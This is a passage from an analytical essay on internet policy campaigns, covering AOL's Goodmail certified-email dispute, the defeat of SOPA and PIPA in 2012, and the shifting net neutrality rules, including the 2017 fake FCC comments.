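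The coalition rejected the offer. "I don't take bribes," said Gilles Frydman, who ran the cancer network. EFF complained that AOL had repackaged an existing list and had left out small businesses and neighbourhood mailing lists. Paying for some charities also didn't address the coalition's main objection, since AOL would still earn more if its free service got worse.

MoveOn's supporters in California took the dispute to their state legislature. After constituents called his office, State Senator Dean Florez told ClickZ (*Calif. Lawmaker to Hold Hearings on AOL E-Mail Plan*) that he was considering banning the service outright or charging AOL for inconveniencing consumers. He held a hearing on 3 April, which Levine, who testified, described in *California Frets about Goodmail* (2006). Several nonprofits told the committee that they could not afford to pay for email, although AOL was not asking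 them to. AOL and Goodmail both accepted that they would owe damages if a phishing message or virus was delivered with Goodmail's stamp. Yahoo declined to attend because it had not yet launched the service. Afterwards, Florez warned that the state would watch AOL's delivery of mail from groups such as the United Farm Workers, and suggested that California might certify senders itself.

Both sides overstated their case about spam. Levine noted that the AOL and Yahoo press releases had wrongly presented Goodmail as a remedy for spam. After the hearing, MoveOn told reporters that Goodmail had been "forced to admit" it was not one, but Search Engine Watch's *MoveOn Muddles AOL/Goodmail Issue* pointed out that Goodmail had already acknowledged this on its website. Its reporter thought MoveOn's accusation of lying distracted from a legitimate concern about the open internet.

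The campaign got its best publicity the following week, when more than 100 petition signers tried to email AOL users a link to DearAOL.com and AOL's servers rejected the messages. EFF put out a press release on the Thursday afternoon, and by its account the block ended about twenty minutes later. Graham told Computerwoche's *Group protests e-mails blocked by AOL* that a software fault had affected 50 or 60 different links since the Wednesday night, and that technicians had been working on it since early Thursday. He would not name the other organisations affected. Neither account proves censorship, but even by AOL's account, a fault in its filters had stopped legitimate mail for most of a day. A group without EFF's access to the press would have struggled to get an explanation.

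### What the campaign obtained

In 2007, EFF described the result as "a sort of detente". AOL and Yahoo had both promised to keep their ordinary allowlists, which accepted senders based on their mailing practices and did not require payment. EFF still opposed Goodmail's business model.

The campaign did not win all the terms that charities received. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities' Messages Bypass Spam Filters* (2006) reported that Goodmail would charge nonprofits nothing in 2006 and one twenty-fifth of a cent per message after that. A charity mailing 100,000 people every week would pay about $2,080 a year at that rate, where a business would pay $13,000. But EFF's first post on the subject, written before the coalition existed, had mentioned a special offer for nonprofits through 2006, and Hansell had already reported a reduced rate for large nonprofits.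 A fundraising consultant also told the *Chronicle* that small charities using home-made mailing software might not meet AOL's technical requirements for the free route without paying for expert help.

The concession most clearly due to the coalition is AOL's offer of 3 March, which AOL said the protest had brought forward. The commitment to keep the Enhanced Whitelist mattered to more senders, but AOL had already made it by 9 February, after complaints from bulk mailers. The campaign made that commitment harder to abandon by getting AOL to repeat it in public and getting a similar one from Yahoo. The proposal went ahead with these changes, so it counts as reshaped.

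### From launch to closure

AOL quietly switched on the service in May 2006. EFF reported in *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* that the first certified message it spotted was a promotion for Overstock.com, an online retailer. The sponsors had talked more about bank statements and disaster appeals.

When Seltzer looked again in February 2007, Goodmail had "just over 300" brands as customers, and he could identify only one bank among them. The American Red Cross had planned a year-long comparison of certified and ordinary appeals but was still setting up the system. Yahoo had only recently begun tests, limited to messages such as receipts and statements. Seltzer saw no sign of the damage the coalition had predicted, and thought this discredited the prediction. The lack of visible damage is weak evidence against the prediction, because few companies were using CertifiedEmail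 and AOL had kept the free lists. Danny O'Brien, who ran the campaign for EFF, agreed that it was too early to judge, but argued that the income would tempt AOL more as its subscription revenue fell.

Goodmail made its largest advance in June 2007, when it signed the internet providers Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Time Warner Cable's Road Runner. This brought its coverage to about 60 per cent of consumer email users, according to MediaPost's *Five More ISPs Offering Goodmail's Certified Email* (2007). EFF worried about these companies more than about AOL. Most Comcast and Verizon email users had accepted the address that came with their connection, so they were less likely to leave over lost mail. The coalition had a bargain with AOL and Yahoo, but the new partners had made it no such promise.

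Yahoo stopped giving certified mail priority on 1 February 2010. In MediaPost's *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*, its product manager said Yahoo could do the same job itself with more control over what its users received. Goodmail shut down on 8 February 2011. Daniel Dreymann, its co-founder and by then its chief executive, blamed the collapse of a sale to a large company that had sent him a term sheet. He had needed the sale to make up for losing Yahoo and "could not sustain the losses" without it, Netimperative reported.

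### Why it failed commercially

Most good senders did not need CertifiedEmail. An executive at Pivotal Veracity, which audited companies' email, told Livingston in 2006 that 92 per cent of its clients' messages already reached AOL inboxes. If those clients spent $250 to certify 100,000 messages, they could get at most 8,000 more delivered. Each extra delivery would cost at least three cents, twelve times the advertised price. Firms that hire auditors probably have better mailing habits than most, but Goodmail turned away firms with worse habits. Richard Gingras, then its chief executive, said that it rejected three out of four applicants, mostly because they drew too many complaints. Free methods of proving who had sent a message were also spreading. *Goodmail shutting down*, a post by the email-delivery consultancy Word to the Wise, recalled that some mailing companies struggled to persuade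 customers to take CertifiedEmail even when Goodmail offered it free. Another trade blog, EmailKarma, said the technology's complexity put marketers off.

Goodmail probably lost its contract with Yahoo because it supervised its customers poorly. Mailbox providers could ignore other certifiers' recommendations, but Goodmail's partners had to deliver whatever it certified. Word to the Wise's *Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email* (2010) reported, citing people in the industry, that Yahoo had complained in mid-2009 about the quality of this mail. Goodmail dropped some clients and stopped accepting new ones, but this apparently did not satisfy Yahoo. The consultancy thought that Goodmail checked applicants properly but then failed to police them. Yahoo's official explanation mentioned only control, so the link to bad senders is the consultancy's inference, though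 a well-informed one. Anyone who sells places on an allowlist, whether for bulk mail or for AI agents, has the same conflict of interest, because expelling a bad customer means giving up its fees.

Return Path's history suggests that paid certification could survive. Return Path also charged senders, but it charged a flat fee, and Yahoo later began automatically showing images in mail from senders Return Path had certified. The buyers and mailbox providers who abandoned Goodmail were therefore not rejecting the principle of senders paying to be trusted.

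No one involved in the closure blamed the protest, which had peaked nearly five years earlier. The campaign may still have hurt Goodmail indirectly by helping to keep a free alternative available. Few companies would have a reason to buy certification if providers treated unpaid mail just as well, a problem raised in the Slashdot essay in 2007. If AOL had ended the Enhanced Whitelist, as ClickZ first reported it would, bulk senders would have had to either pay Goodmail or let AOL strip the images and links from their mail. AOL gave up that way of creating demand in early February 2006, when most complaints came from its commercial senders and Goodmail's competitors.

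## SOPA and PIPA: moving votes in Congress

In 2011 members of Congress introduced two bills against foreign websites that sold counterfeit goods or offered pirated films, music and software. The House bill was called the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), and the Senate's was the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). American courts can rarely reach a website's owner abroad, so the bills would have placed duties on the American companies that connect such sites to their visitors and income. Shoppers could ignore the Clipper phone, and AOL could soften its plan to quiet its critics, but a statute would have bound every company it covered, so opponents had to stop the bills in Congress. They did so in January 2012, before either chamber had voted.

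### What the bills would have required

Both bills let the Attorney General sue the operator of a foreign site or, if investigators could not find one, the site's domain name, which is the address people type to reach it. If a judge agreed that the site met the bill's definition of an infringing site, the government could serve the order on four kinds of company. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, a briefing for members of Congress, describes what each would have had to do:

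| Company | Duty under the order | Who could obtain the order |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers and others that look up domain names | Stop the name from leading to the site | Attorney General only |
| Search engines | Remove or disable links to the site | Attorney General only |
| Payment firms | Stop processing US customers' payments to the site | Attorney General, or a copyright or trademark owner |
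| Advertising services | Stop placing advertisements on the site or for it | Attorney General, or a copyright or trademark owner |

SOPA gave companies five days to comply unless the court set another deadline. PIPA's requirements for internet providers covered only domain name lookups, whereas SOPA required providers to take reasonable steps to keep American subscribers from reaching the site at all. Under either bill, a company could defend itself by showing that it lacked the technical means to comply without an unreasonable economic burden.

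Under both bills, copyright and trademark owners could act against American sites as well as foreign ones, but only by cutting off the sites' money. PIPA required them to get a court order first. SOPA, as introduced, let them start with a letter to a payment firm or advertising service, which would then have five days to drop the accused site. The site's owner could respond with a sworn denial, and the dispute would go to court if the accuser pursued it. Anyone who knowingly made a false claim in the letter or the denial would owe damages.

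Companies that host other people's material worried most about how SOPA defined an offending site. The definition included any site whose operator took "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability" that people were using it to infringe copyright. Critics argued that YouTube and Dropbox would have to police their users to stay outside that definition. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected such companies as long as they removed infringing material when the copyright owner complained, and did not require them to search for it.

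### The case for the bills

Senator Patrick Leahy, who had questioned the Clipper chip in 1994, introduced PIPA to close a gap in enforcement against foreign websites, and he chaired the committee that approved it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Report 112-39* (2011) explains that a shop selling fake medicines in the United States would face lawsuits and prosecution, while a foreign website selling them could take American credit cards, carry advertisements from trusted brands and appear in search results with little risk to its owner. US customs officers had begun seizing the domain names of such sites, taking 350 between June 2010 and November 2011, but they could seize only names registered in the United States.

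The committee cited an industry-backed estimate that copyright piracy cost $58 billion in output a year and about 375,000 jobs, but admitted that such estimates were hard to confirm. In January 2012, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a detailed attack on the $58 billion figure. But the sponsors' legal argument did not depend on the total. A site that sells only counterfeits breaks the law regardless of how much it costs the economy, and the sponsors could point to real sites that no American court could shut down.

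They also had an answer to free-speech objections. Floyd Abrams, a leading First Amendment lawyer, told the committee that no free country protects the activity of sites dedicated to infringement. The bills used the ordinary federal injunction rules, which normally give the accused notice and a chance to respond. After complaints about an earlier bill, the committee had narrowed its definition of an infringing site, accepting that some criminal sites would escape. The committee listed well over a hundred supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce, Walmart, Pfizer, Netflix, Microsoft and the labour federation AFL-CIO, which had joined the DearAOL campaign five years earlier.

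### The engineers' objection

Computers find one another by number. The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as senate.gov into the right number. A user's computer normally sends the name to a server run by its internet provider, which fetches the answer from servers that the name's owner controls. An attacker who slips a false answer into this exchange can send a bank's customer to a fake bank. Since the 1990s engineers had been developing a defence called DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), which uses digital signatures:

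1. The owner of a name signs the record that links it to a number.
2. The internet provider's server passes on the record with its signature.
3. The user's computer checks the signature and rejects any answer that the owner did not sign.

Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) argued in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* that PIPA would order internet providers to replace DNS answers, which DNSSEC exists to prevent. Under the bill, visitors to a blocked site would be sent to a notice written by the Attorney General. A provider does not hold the site owner's private key, so it cannot sign the substitute answer, and a computer that checks signatures would reject it as a forgery. The provider could instead return no answer, but then the computer could not tell a court order from a fault or an attack. If software makers responded by accepting unsigned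 answers whenever signed ones failed to arrive, attackers could block the signed answers to get forged ones accepted.

The five engineers also thought the blocking would not work. After American officials seized the domain name of TVShack, a site offering films and television, its operators moved to a new name and traffic soon recovered. Under PIPA, users could reach a blocked site under its old name by switching to one of tens of millions of public DNS servers, many of them abroad. Criminals would run some of those servers, and internet providers would lose data they use to detect infected computers.

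Leahy's committee conceded that people could get around the blocks, but argued that many visitors did not want to break the law and had been tricked by sites that looked genuine. That is a good argument for fake medicines, because a buyer who thinks she is using a real pharmacy has no reason to look for the site's new address. It is weaker for free films, which people usually know are pirated.

Supporters of the bills replied to the security objections that providers already filtered spam and malicious software without harming the internet, and that DNSSEC could be adjusted to allow for court orders. The engineers acknowledged that few applications yet checked signatures themselves, so in 2011 the conflict was mostly a future problem. But three administrations had promoted DNSSEC as a matter of national security, and any exception for court orders would have to be one that attackers could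 not imitate.

The engineers were hard to dismiss as supporters of piracy. They backed PIPA's aims and its measures to cut off infringing sites' payments and advertising. Paul Vixie, one of the five, wrote on CircleID (2011) that all of them owned copyrights and did not believe "content wants to be free".

### From COICA to the blackout

The first version of the proposal was the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA), which Leahy and the Republican senator Orrin Hatch introduced on 20 September 2010. Eight days later EFF published a letter from 87 internet engineers warning that it would fragment the domain name system. Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, started a petition that eventually gathered more than 300,000 signatures, and the Republican consultant Patrick Ruffini set up a conservative counterpart, Don't Censor the Net. The committee still approved COICA 19–0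 on 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then blocked it until the session ended.

Leahy brought the idea back as PIPA on 12 May 2011. His committee approved it by voice vote two weeks later, and Wyden placed a hold on it the same day. A hold is a senator's notice that he will refuse the unanimous consent by which the Senate usually takes up bills. Three other senators later joined him, including Maria Cantwell, who had received Al Gore's letter on the Clipper chip in 1994 as a House member.

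Representative Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced SOPA on 26 October. On 15 November, companies including AOL, Google, Facebook and Twitter sent a joint letter of objection to the leaders of the House and Senate judiciary committees. Campaigners staged "American Censorship Day" on 16 November, when the House committee held its hearing (House Judiciary Committee, 2011). Websites covered up parts of their own pages and directed visitors to their representatives, and the blogging service Tumblr connected its users directly to Congress. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had endorsed PIPA, turned against SOPA on 21 November.

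Smith's committee spent 15 and 16 December on 60 proposed amendments and adjourned without finishing. The next day Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, moved to overcome Wyden's hold and scheduled the vote for 24 January. On 21 December the House committee published a list of companies that supported SOPA, hoping to show that the bill was good for business, and opponents used the list to choose targets for a boycott. A user of the discussion site Reddit announced that he would move 51 domain names away from the domain registration company Go Daddy. Other customers followed, and Go Daddy dropped its support for SOPA on 23 December.

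On 14 January, the White House (2012) replied to two petitions that had 103,785 signatures between them by the day of the blackout. Three officials wrote that the administration would not support a bill that reduced free expression or increased cybersecurity risk. They said that new laws must not tamper with the domain name system, and warned specifically about harm to DNSSEC. They also asked Congress to pass a law against foreign piracy that year, and ABC News' *White House Responds to Online Piracy Petitions* (2012) reported that the administration would neither openly condemn nor affirm SOPA. Both sponsors had already begun to retreat on domain names. Leahy had proposed further study before those provisions took effect, and Smith had said he would remove them from SOPA. The engineers had therefore largely won their argument before the blackout, but the measures on search, payments and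 advertising remained in the bills.

On Wednesday 18 January, after a discussion among more than 2,000 contributors, Wikipedia replaced its English pages with a protest message for a day. Reddit and thousands of smaller sites also went dark. Google kept its search engine running but linked from its home page to a petition, which millions signed. Several million people phoned or emailed Congress. On Friday Reid postponed the vote "in light of recent events", and moments later Smith put off further work on SOPA. U.S. Congress' *Bill Summary & Status* records that the Senate withdrew Reid's motion on 23 January. The last action that U.S. Congress lists for SOPA is the unfinished committee session of 16 December. Both bills therefore count as blocked.

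Between the blackout and the postponement, the Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a file-storage service based in Hong Kong, and had its founders detained. Benkler (2012), in *Seven Lessons from SOPA/PIPA/Megaupload and Four Proposals*, took this as proof that prosecutors needed no new powers. The case only partly supports that conclusion, because Megaupload used a .com address and an American company runs the .com registry. The bills targeted sites whose domain names were managed outside the United States.

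### How many members changed position

The news organisation ProPublica had been tracking every member's public position on the two bills. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* compares the count on Wednesday morning with the count early on Thursday:

| Position | Before the blackout | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning against | (no such category) | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

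At least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, and ProPublica found nobody who announced new support. By Thursday evening, the same tracker listed 63 members in favour and 122 against, according to Neowin's *SOPA opposition in Congress grows to 122 members*.

ProPublica's chart of these figures left out undecided members, which made support appear to collapse from 72 to 39 per cent. In *Graphic Sociology opposes PIPA/SOPA*, Alec Campbell of Reed College pointed out this problem, recalculated the shares for the whole of Congress, and found that support fell from 15 to 12 per cent while opposition rose from 6 to 19. He suspected that the protest had mostly made members declare a view they already leaned towards.

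The table supports Campbell. Only 15 members left the supporters' column, so at most 15 of the 70 new opponents had switched sides, and at least 55 had previously taken no public position. His figures slightly understate the shift, though, because he counted the 41 members leaning against the bills as undecided. Support was also weaker than the column suggested. ProPublica kept Senator Ben Cardin there because he was still a co-sponsor, although he had said he would not vote for PIPA as written.

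Some observers thought PIPA was already in trouble. During the protest, the *New York Times* wrote that "no one expects it to get 60 votes", the number needed to end debate. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) questioned whether this was premature, since declared supporters still outnumbered opponents by 76 to 31. Because the *Times* was writing during the blackout, its remark cannot show what would have happened without the protest. In December, Reid had thought the bill worth a vote. He called off the vote two days after the protest, four days before it was due.

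### Grassroots or Google?

*Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) is the most detailed study of the campaign. The researchers collected 9,757 online stories that mentioned COICA, PIPA or SOPA between September 2010 and the end of January 2012. Their software started with an archive of news sites and blogs and followed links to other relevant pages until it found nothing new. They then mapped the links between the sites week by week. Four people sorted the sites by type, and agreement was close when two of them coded the same 147 sites. The team also read many of the stories and talked informally with participants.

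They treated a link as a sign that the writer thought a page worth citing. By that measure, Techdirt, a small technology news site run by Mike Masnick, led over the whole period with 337 incoming links. EFF had 315, Reddit 281, Wikipedia 275, the *New York Times* 78 and Google 64. Specialist technology media published 3,272 of the stories, more than general news outlets did, although there were about half as many specialist outlets. The most cited single page belonged to the American Censorship campaign.

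Individuals and experts reached a wide audience when better-known sites passed their work on, a pattern the researchers call an "attention backbone". Few people linked directly to Sanchez's article on the $58 billion estimate, but Techdirt and EFF did, and Reddit users then linked to Techdirt. Law professors, engineers and the Reddit user who proposed the Go Daddy boycott reached a wide audience the same way. Conservative and liberal sites both took part. In the researchers' account, these individuals and experts changed the question from how to save jobs from piracy to whether Congress should censor the internet, and large companies joined the debate after that.

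The opposing view, which Benkler and colleagues summarise as "Google and Facebook have come to town", is that a rich new industry had learned to lobby against a rich old one. Both the early lobbying and the timing of the shift in Congress give this view some support. Consumer electronics firms opposed COICA from its first weeks, and venture capitalists wrote to Congress about PIPA in June 2011. Advocacy groups and technology journalists made their case for fourteen months, but the only visible obstacle in Congress was Wyden and the few senators who joined him. The large shift came when, on a single day, some of the world's most visited sites urged their users to contact Congress. Chris Dodd, the former senator who led Hollywood's trade association, responded by asking to negotiate with the technology industry. Benkler complained that technology companies had no right to bargain for the millions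 of people who had taken part.

Benkler and colleagues answer the claim that Google ran the campaign by pointing to the order of events. Small groups wrote the arguments, built the tools for contacting Congress and tested the blackout idea in November, before Wikipedia or Google made any such protest. They also note that Wikipedia, which was central to the protest, is a nonprofit whose volunteers debated the decision in public. These are good reasons to reject the claim, but they do not show that the campaign would have succeeded without the large companies, and the study's method cannot show that.

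Links record what writers chose to cite, not how many people saw a page. Google ranks 22nd, even though a petition link on its home page could reach far more people than a year of Techdirt articles. Links also don't always signal approval. The House committee's list of SOPA supporters ranked high partly because boycotters were using it. The researchers left out Facebook, Twitter and email, and they had no record of private meetings, where most lobbying happens. Most importantly, they collected no evidence about how legislators made up their minds. They inferred from ProPublica's count and the dates that the protest was decisive.

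The researchers admit most of this, calling the case a single study under the most favourable conditions and conceding that behind-the-scenes work may have mattered more than their methods could detect. Yet in the same paragraph they conclude that the day's events "cannot be understood in terms of lobbying or backroom deals", which is more than the link data can support. Benkler also took part in the politics. His essay of 25 January 2012 urged the movement to go on and roll back existing copyright law. In it he thought it too early to say whether technology companies had used the public or the reverse, and guessed "a little bit of both". The evidence fits that guess better than the firmer conclusion of 2013, because the activists supplied the arguments and the plan, and the biggest sites supplied the audience. Corporate money alone does not explain the outcome, since the bills' supporters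 also had plenty of it.

### Why stopping a bill is easier than passing one

Benkler calls the American legislature "veto-rich" and notes that resisting a law takes much less power than passing one. PIPA's opponents needed to stop it at only one stage of the process. Wyden alone kept the bill off the floor from May, and his hold gave other opponents eight months to organise.

On the evening after the blackout, ProPublica counted 37 senators for PIPA, 22 against and 41 undeclared. Most of the 37 had signed up long before the protest, and nearly all the senators who had declared a position since were opponents. EFF counted 19 new opponents on the day of the blackout, seven of them former co-sponsors. Neowin observed that the bill would have passed if the undeclared senators had split in the same proportion as the others, which would have given it about 63 votes. Supporters needed 23 of the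 41 undeclared senators to reach 60 votes, while opponents needed only 19 to reach the 41 that would block the bill. In Congress as a whole, fewer than a quarter of members had declared against the two bills when the leaders gave up on them.

Opponents faced the same obstacles when they wanted a law of their own. Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa proposed an alternative, the OPEN Act, which would have let a federal trade agency order payment firms and advertisers to drop foreign infringing sites. It left domain names and search engines alone, but it did not pass either. Benkler wanted Congress to loosen the copyright rules of 1998 as well, but Hollywood could now use the Senate's holds and 60-vote threshold to block that. The defeat of January 2012 also did not prevent anyone from introducing a new site-blocking bill in a later Congress.

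## Net neutrality: winning a rule and losing it

Net neutrality is the principle that companies selling internet connections should treat all lawful traffic alike. Under a typical rule, an operator such as Comcast or Verizon may not block a website, slow it down, or charge its owner for faster delivery. While the campaigners behind the 2012 blackout needed Congress to do nothing, supporters of net neutrality needed the FCC to write a rule, judges to uphold it, and later commissioners to leave it alone. They got the rule they wanted in 2015, lost it in 2017, got it back in 2024, and lost it again in January 2025.

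### What each side feared

Advocates worried because a broadband operator controls the connection between its subscribers and everything they look at online. A cable company that also sells television has a reason to slow a rival's video streams. An operator could also charge websites for a fast lane, which Google could afford and a new competitor might not. It would earn more from selling priority if its ordinary service were poor, as with AOL's paid email. Many American households have only one or two fast connections to choose from, so they cannot easily leave an operator that does these things.

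Campaigners' best early example was Comcast, which in 2007 interfered with subscribers' use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The FCC had published voluntary net neutrality principles in 2005 and tried to enforce them against Comcast in 2008, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the agency had no power to do so.

Operators mostly said they did not block websites and had no plans to. They objected to Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, which advocates wanted the FCC to use. Congress wrote it for telephone monopolies, and it allows the agency to regulate prices. In both 2015 and 2024 the FCC promised not to use many of its Title II powers on broadband, but a later commission could withdraw the promise. Operators argued that investors would put less into networks if a regulator might one day set prices. They also wanted the freedom to offer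 priority to services such as video calls, which are disrupted by delays that nobody would notice in an email.

In 2017 the FCC accepted the argument that the rules discouraged investment, relying partly on studies that found network spending had fallen after 2015. Advocates calculated spending differently, and the campaign group Free Press (2025) still argues that nobody has proved how burdensome the rules were for companies that "routinely crow about how profitable they remain". The 2015 rules were in force for only three years, and operators' spending also varies with equipment upgrades, mergers and taxes, so comparing spending before and after the rules gives little evidence for either side.

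### The legal question

The FCC's power to impose net neutrality depends on which of two legal categories broadband falls into. A telecommunications service carries whatever its customers send to the places they choose, without altering it. Its provider is a common carrier, like a telephone company, and must serve everyone on reasonable terms. An information service lets people acquire, store, process or retrieve information by means of telecommunications, and the FCC has little power over its provider. Congress adopted these definitions in 1996, when many people reached the internet by dialling AOL. The phone company carried the call and AOL supplied the email and web pages, so the two categories were easy to tell apart. A modern broadband company carries the traffic and also does some processing, such as looking up domain names.

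Advocates say that customers are paying for the connection and that the processing only helps it work, while operators say that customers are paying for the ability to reach and use information. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, argued in court that Congress had deliberately put information services under light regulation and that the agency could not undo this by relabelling them, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client notice *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC’s “Net Neutrality” Order* (2025).

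In 2005 the Supreme Court found the statute's definition of a telecommunications service ambiguous and let the FCC treat cable broadband as an information service. The Court was applying the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law even if they would have read it differently. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) shows how this doctrine let the FCC switch its rules back and forth, as long as it explained each change.

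### How the rule changed hands

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | FCC, 3–2 | Banned blocking, and unreasonable discrimination by fixed-line operators | A 1996 law on encouraging broadband; broadband remained an information service |
| January 2014 | Federal appeals court in Washington, *Verizon v. FCC* | Struck down both bans | The FCC may impose a common carrier's duties only on common carriers |
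| February 2015 | FCC, 3–2 | Banned blocking, slowing and paid priority | The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service |
| June 2016 | Same court, 2–1 | Upheld the 2015 rules | *Chevron* |
| December 2017 | FCC, 3–2 | Repealed the rules | The FCC moved broadband back to information service |
| May 2018 | Senate, 52–47 | Voted to cancel the repeal, but the House never voted | Congressional Review Act |
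| October 2019 | Same court, *Mozilla v. FCC* | Upheld the repeal, but not the FCC's ban on state rules | *Chevron*; the FCC had given up the power it would need to overrule states |
| April 2024 | FCC, 3–2 | Restored the 2015 rules | The FCC reclassified broadband again |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati (the Sixth Circuit) | Struck down the 2024 rules | The judges' own reading of the statute: broadband is an information service |

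In 2010 the commission tried to avoid a fight over classification by leaving broadband as an information service. *Verizon v. FCC* ended that approach in 2014. The judges accepted that the commission had some authority to regulate broadband, but ruled that it could not impose common carrier duties on companies it had classified as information service providers. Any later commission that wanted to ban blocking or paid priority would first have to reclassify broadband under Title II, which meant a fight with the operators.

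The Senate vote came closest to overturning the repeal. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority of each chamber can cancel a recent agency rule, so supporters did not face the 60-vote threshold that had helped PIPA's opponents. The measure passed the Senate with the votes of all 49 Democrats and independents and three Republicans. House Republican leaders declined to schedule a vote, supporters could not collect the 218 signatures needed to force one, and President Trump could have vetoed the measure anyway. In 2019 a new Democratic majority in the House passed a bill to restore the rules, but Senate Republican leaders did not take it up.

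The final change came from a case about fishing boats, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The FCC had adopted its new rules two months earlier, and the Sixth Circuit suspended them in August before they took effect. *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules* (Brown, Augustino and Mercer, 2025) describes the final ruling against the rules as unsurprising given that suspension. The judges wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". They thought broadband plainly fitted the definition of an information service because it offers users the capability to reach material that other companies provide.

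Free Press, which had joined the case to defend the rules, replied that on this reading a telephone call is an information service too, because each caller retrieves information from the other. The court distinguished knowledge in a person's mind from data in a computer. Free Press pointed out that phone calls now travel as digital data and that much internet traffic consists of live human voices. The objection exposes a weak distinction in the opinion, but it does not prove that broadband belongs in the other category, because Congress did not have a modern connection in mind when it wrote the statute.

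### Two campaigns, two commissions

The president chooses the FCC's chairman, and no party may hold more than three of its five seats. Two large campaigns, three years apart, asked the same agency for the same protections:

| | 2014–2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Chairman Tom Wheeler's draft, which would have allowed some paid priority | Chairman Ajit Pai's plan to repeal the 2015 rules |
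| Comments | Nearly 4 million | More than 22 million, nearly 18 million of them fake |
| Main protest | Websites showed "loading" icons for a day, as if an operator had slowed them down | Websites including Google, Facebook and Amazon joined a "Day of Action" |
| President | Obama publicly asked for reclassification | Trump had made Pai chairman |
| Majority on the FCC | Three Democrats to two Republicans | Three Republicans to two Democrats at the final vote |
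| Result | The FCC adopted the rules that campaigners wanted | The FCC repealed them |

Wheeler, who had led the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, published his draft in May 2014. It would have banned blocking but let operators charge websites for better delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms. In June the comedian John Oliver told viewers of his HBO programme to write to the FCC, and the agency's comment system struggled with the traffic. Nine months later the commission banned paid priority outright. By the definitions used for the other cases, the campaign reshaped the proposal.

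Several things had pushed Wheeler in the same direction. The *Verizon* ruling had left reclassification as the only secure basis for strong rules, and the other two Democrats on the commission, whose votes he needed, wanted more than his draft offered. In November 2014 Obama publicly called for Title II. Republicans accused him of pressuring an independent agency, and a Senate committee investigated. Techdirt, a strong supporter of the rules, still mocks that response as manufactured outrage. Obama's statement came after the comments and protests, so the campaign may have influenced him as well as Wheeler. Nobody has established how much each of these pressures contributed to Wheeler's decision.

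The 2017 campaign to keep the rules failed completely, although it had more comments and richer corporate allies than the campaign that won them, and Oliver again asked his viewers to write. Supporters were now trying to stop a change, as SOPA's opponents had, but repeal needed only three commissioners, and three had already decided. One of them was Pai, who had voted against the rules in 2015 and had said before becoming chairman that their days were numbered. The failure helps show that the public could give arguments and political cover to a majority that was willing to act, but could not persuade commissioners who opposed the rules.

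### The fake comments

New York's attorney general began investigating the 2017 comments while the repeal was still pending, after people found their names on messages they had not written. Her office published its findings in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, summarised them for the Associated Press:

- **Paid for by the industry:** more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade associations, spent $4.2 million on generating them.
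- **Sent by one person:** more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, all from a 19-year-old in California.
- **Unexplained:** another 1.6 million fake comments against repeal, many with addresses outside the United States.

The industry therefore paid about 49 cents per fake comment. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports that three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of the money, and that the same campaign sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents described the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

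The fraud happened several contracts away from the companies that paid. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign* describes one chain in which Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another firm, which in turn hired a small advertising company in California. The advertising company said its online ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign a comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers had stolen and posted online in 2016. It took most of the rest from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. Other contractors offered gift cards and similar prizes to collect people's details.

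Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud and concluded that they had broken no law, although the campaign's organisers had ignored "several significant red flags", a phrase quoted in Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three contractors paid a total of $4.4 million, and three more later paid $615,000, according to the New York Attorney General's office's *New York Attorney General James Secures $615,000 from Companies*. Together they paid more than the industry had spent on the comments, but the companies that ordered the campaign paid no penalty.

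The fakes probably did not decide the repeal. Slightly more of them opposed it (9.3 million) than supported it (8.5 million), and Pai's majority would have voted the same way without any comments. But the fakes made it harder to use the comments as evidence of public opinion. If investigators found all the fakes, about 4 million comments were real, roughly as many as the FCC received in 2014, though few officials or reporters could have identified them at the time. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argued that investigators caught the scheme only because it was crude, and that artificial intelligence would let the next one produce convincing comments in bulk. The attorney general's recommendations included safeguards against automated bulk submissions and proof that people had consented. These would do more against comments filed under real people's names without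 permission than against well-written comments from invented people.

### Dependence on elections and judges

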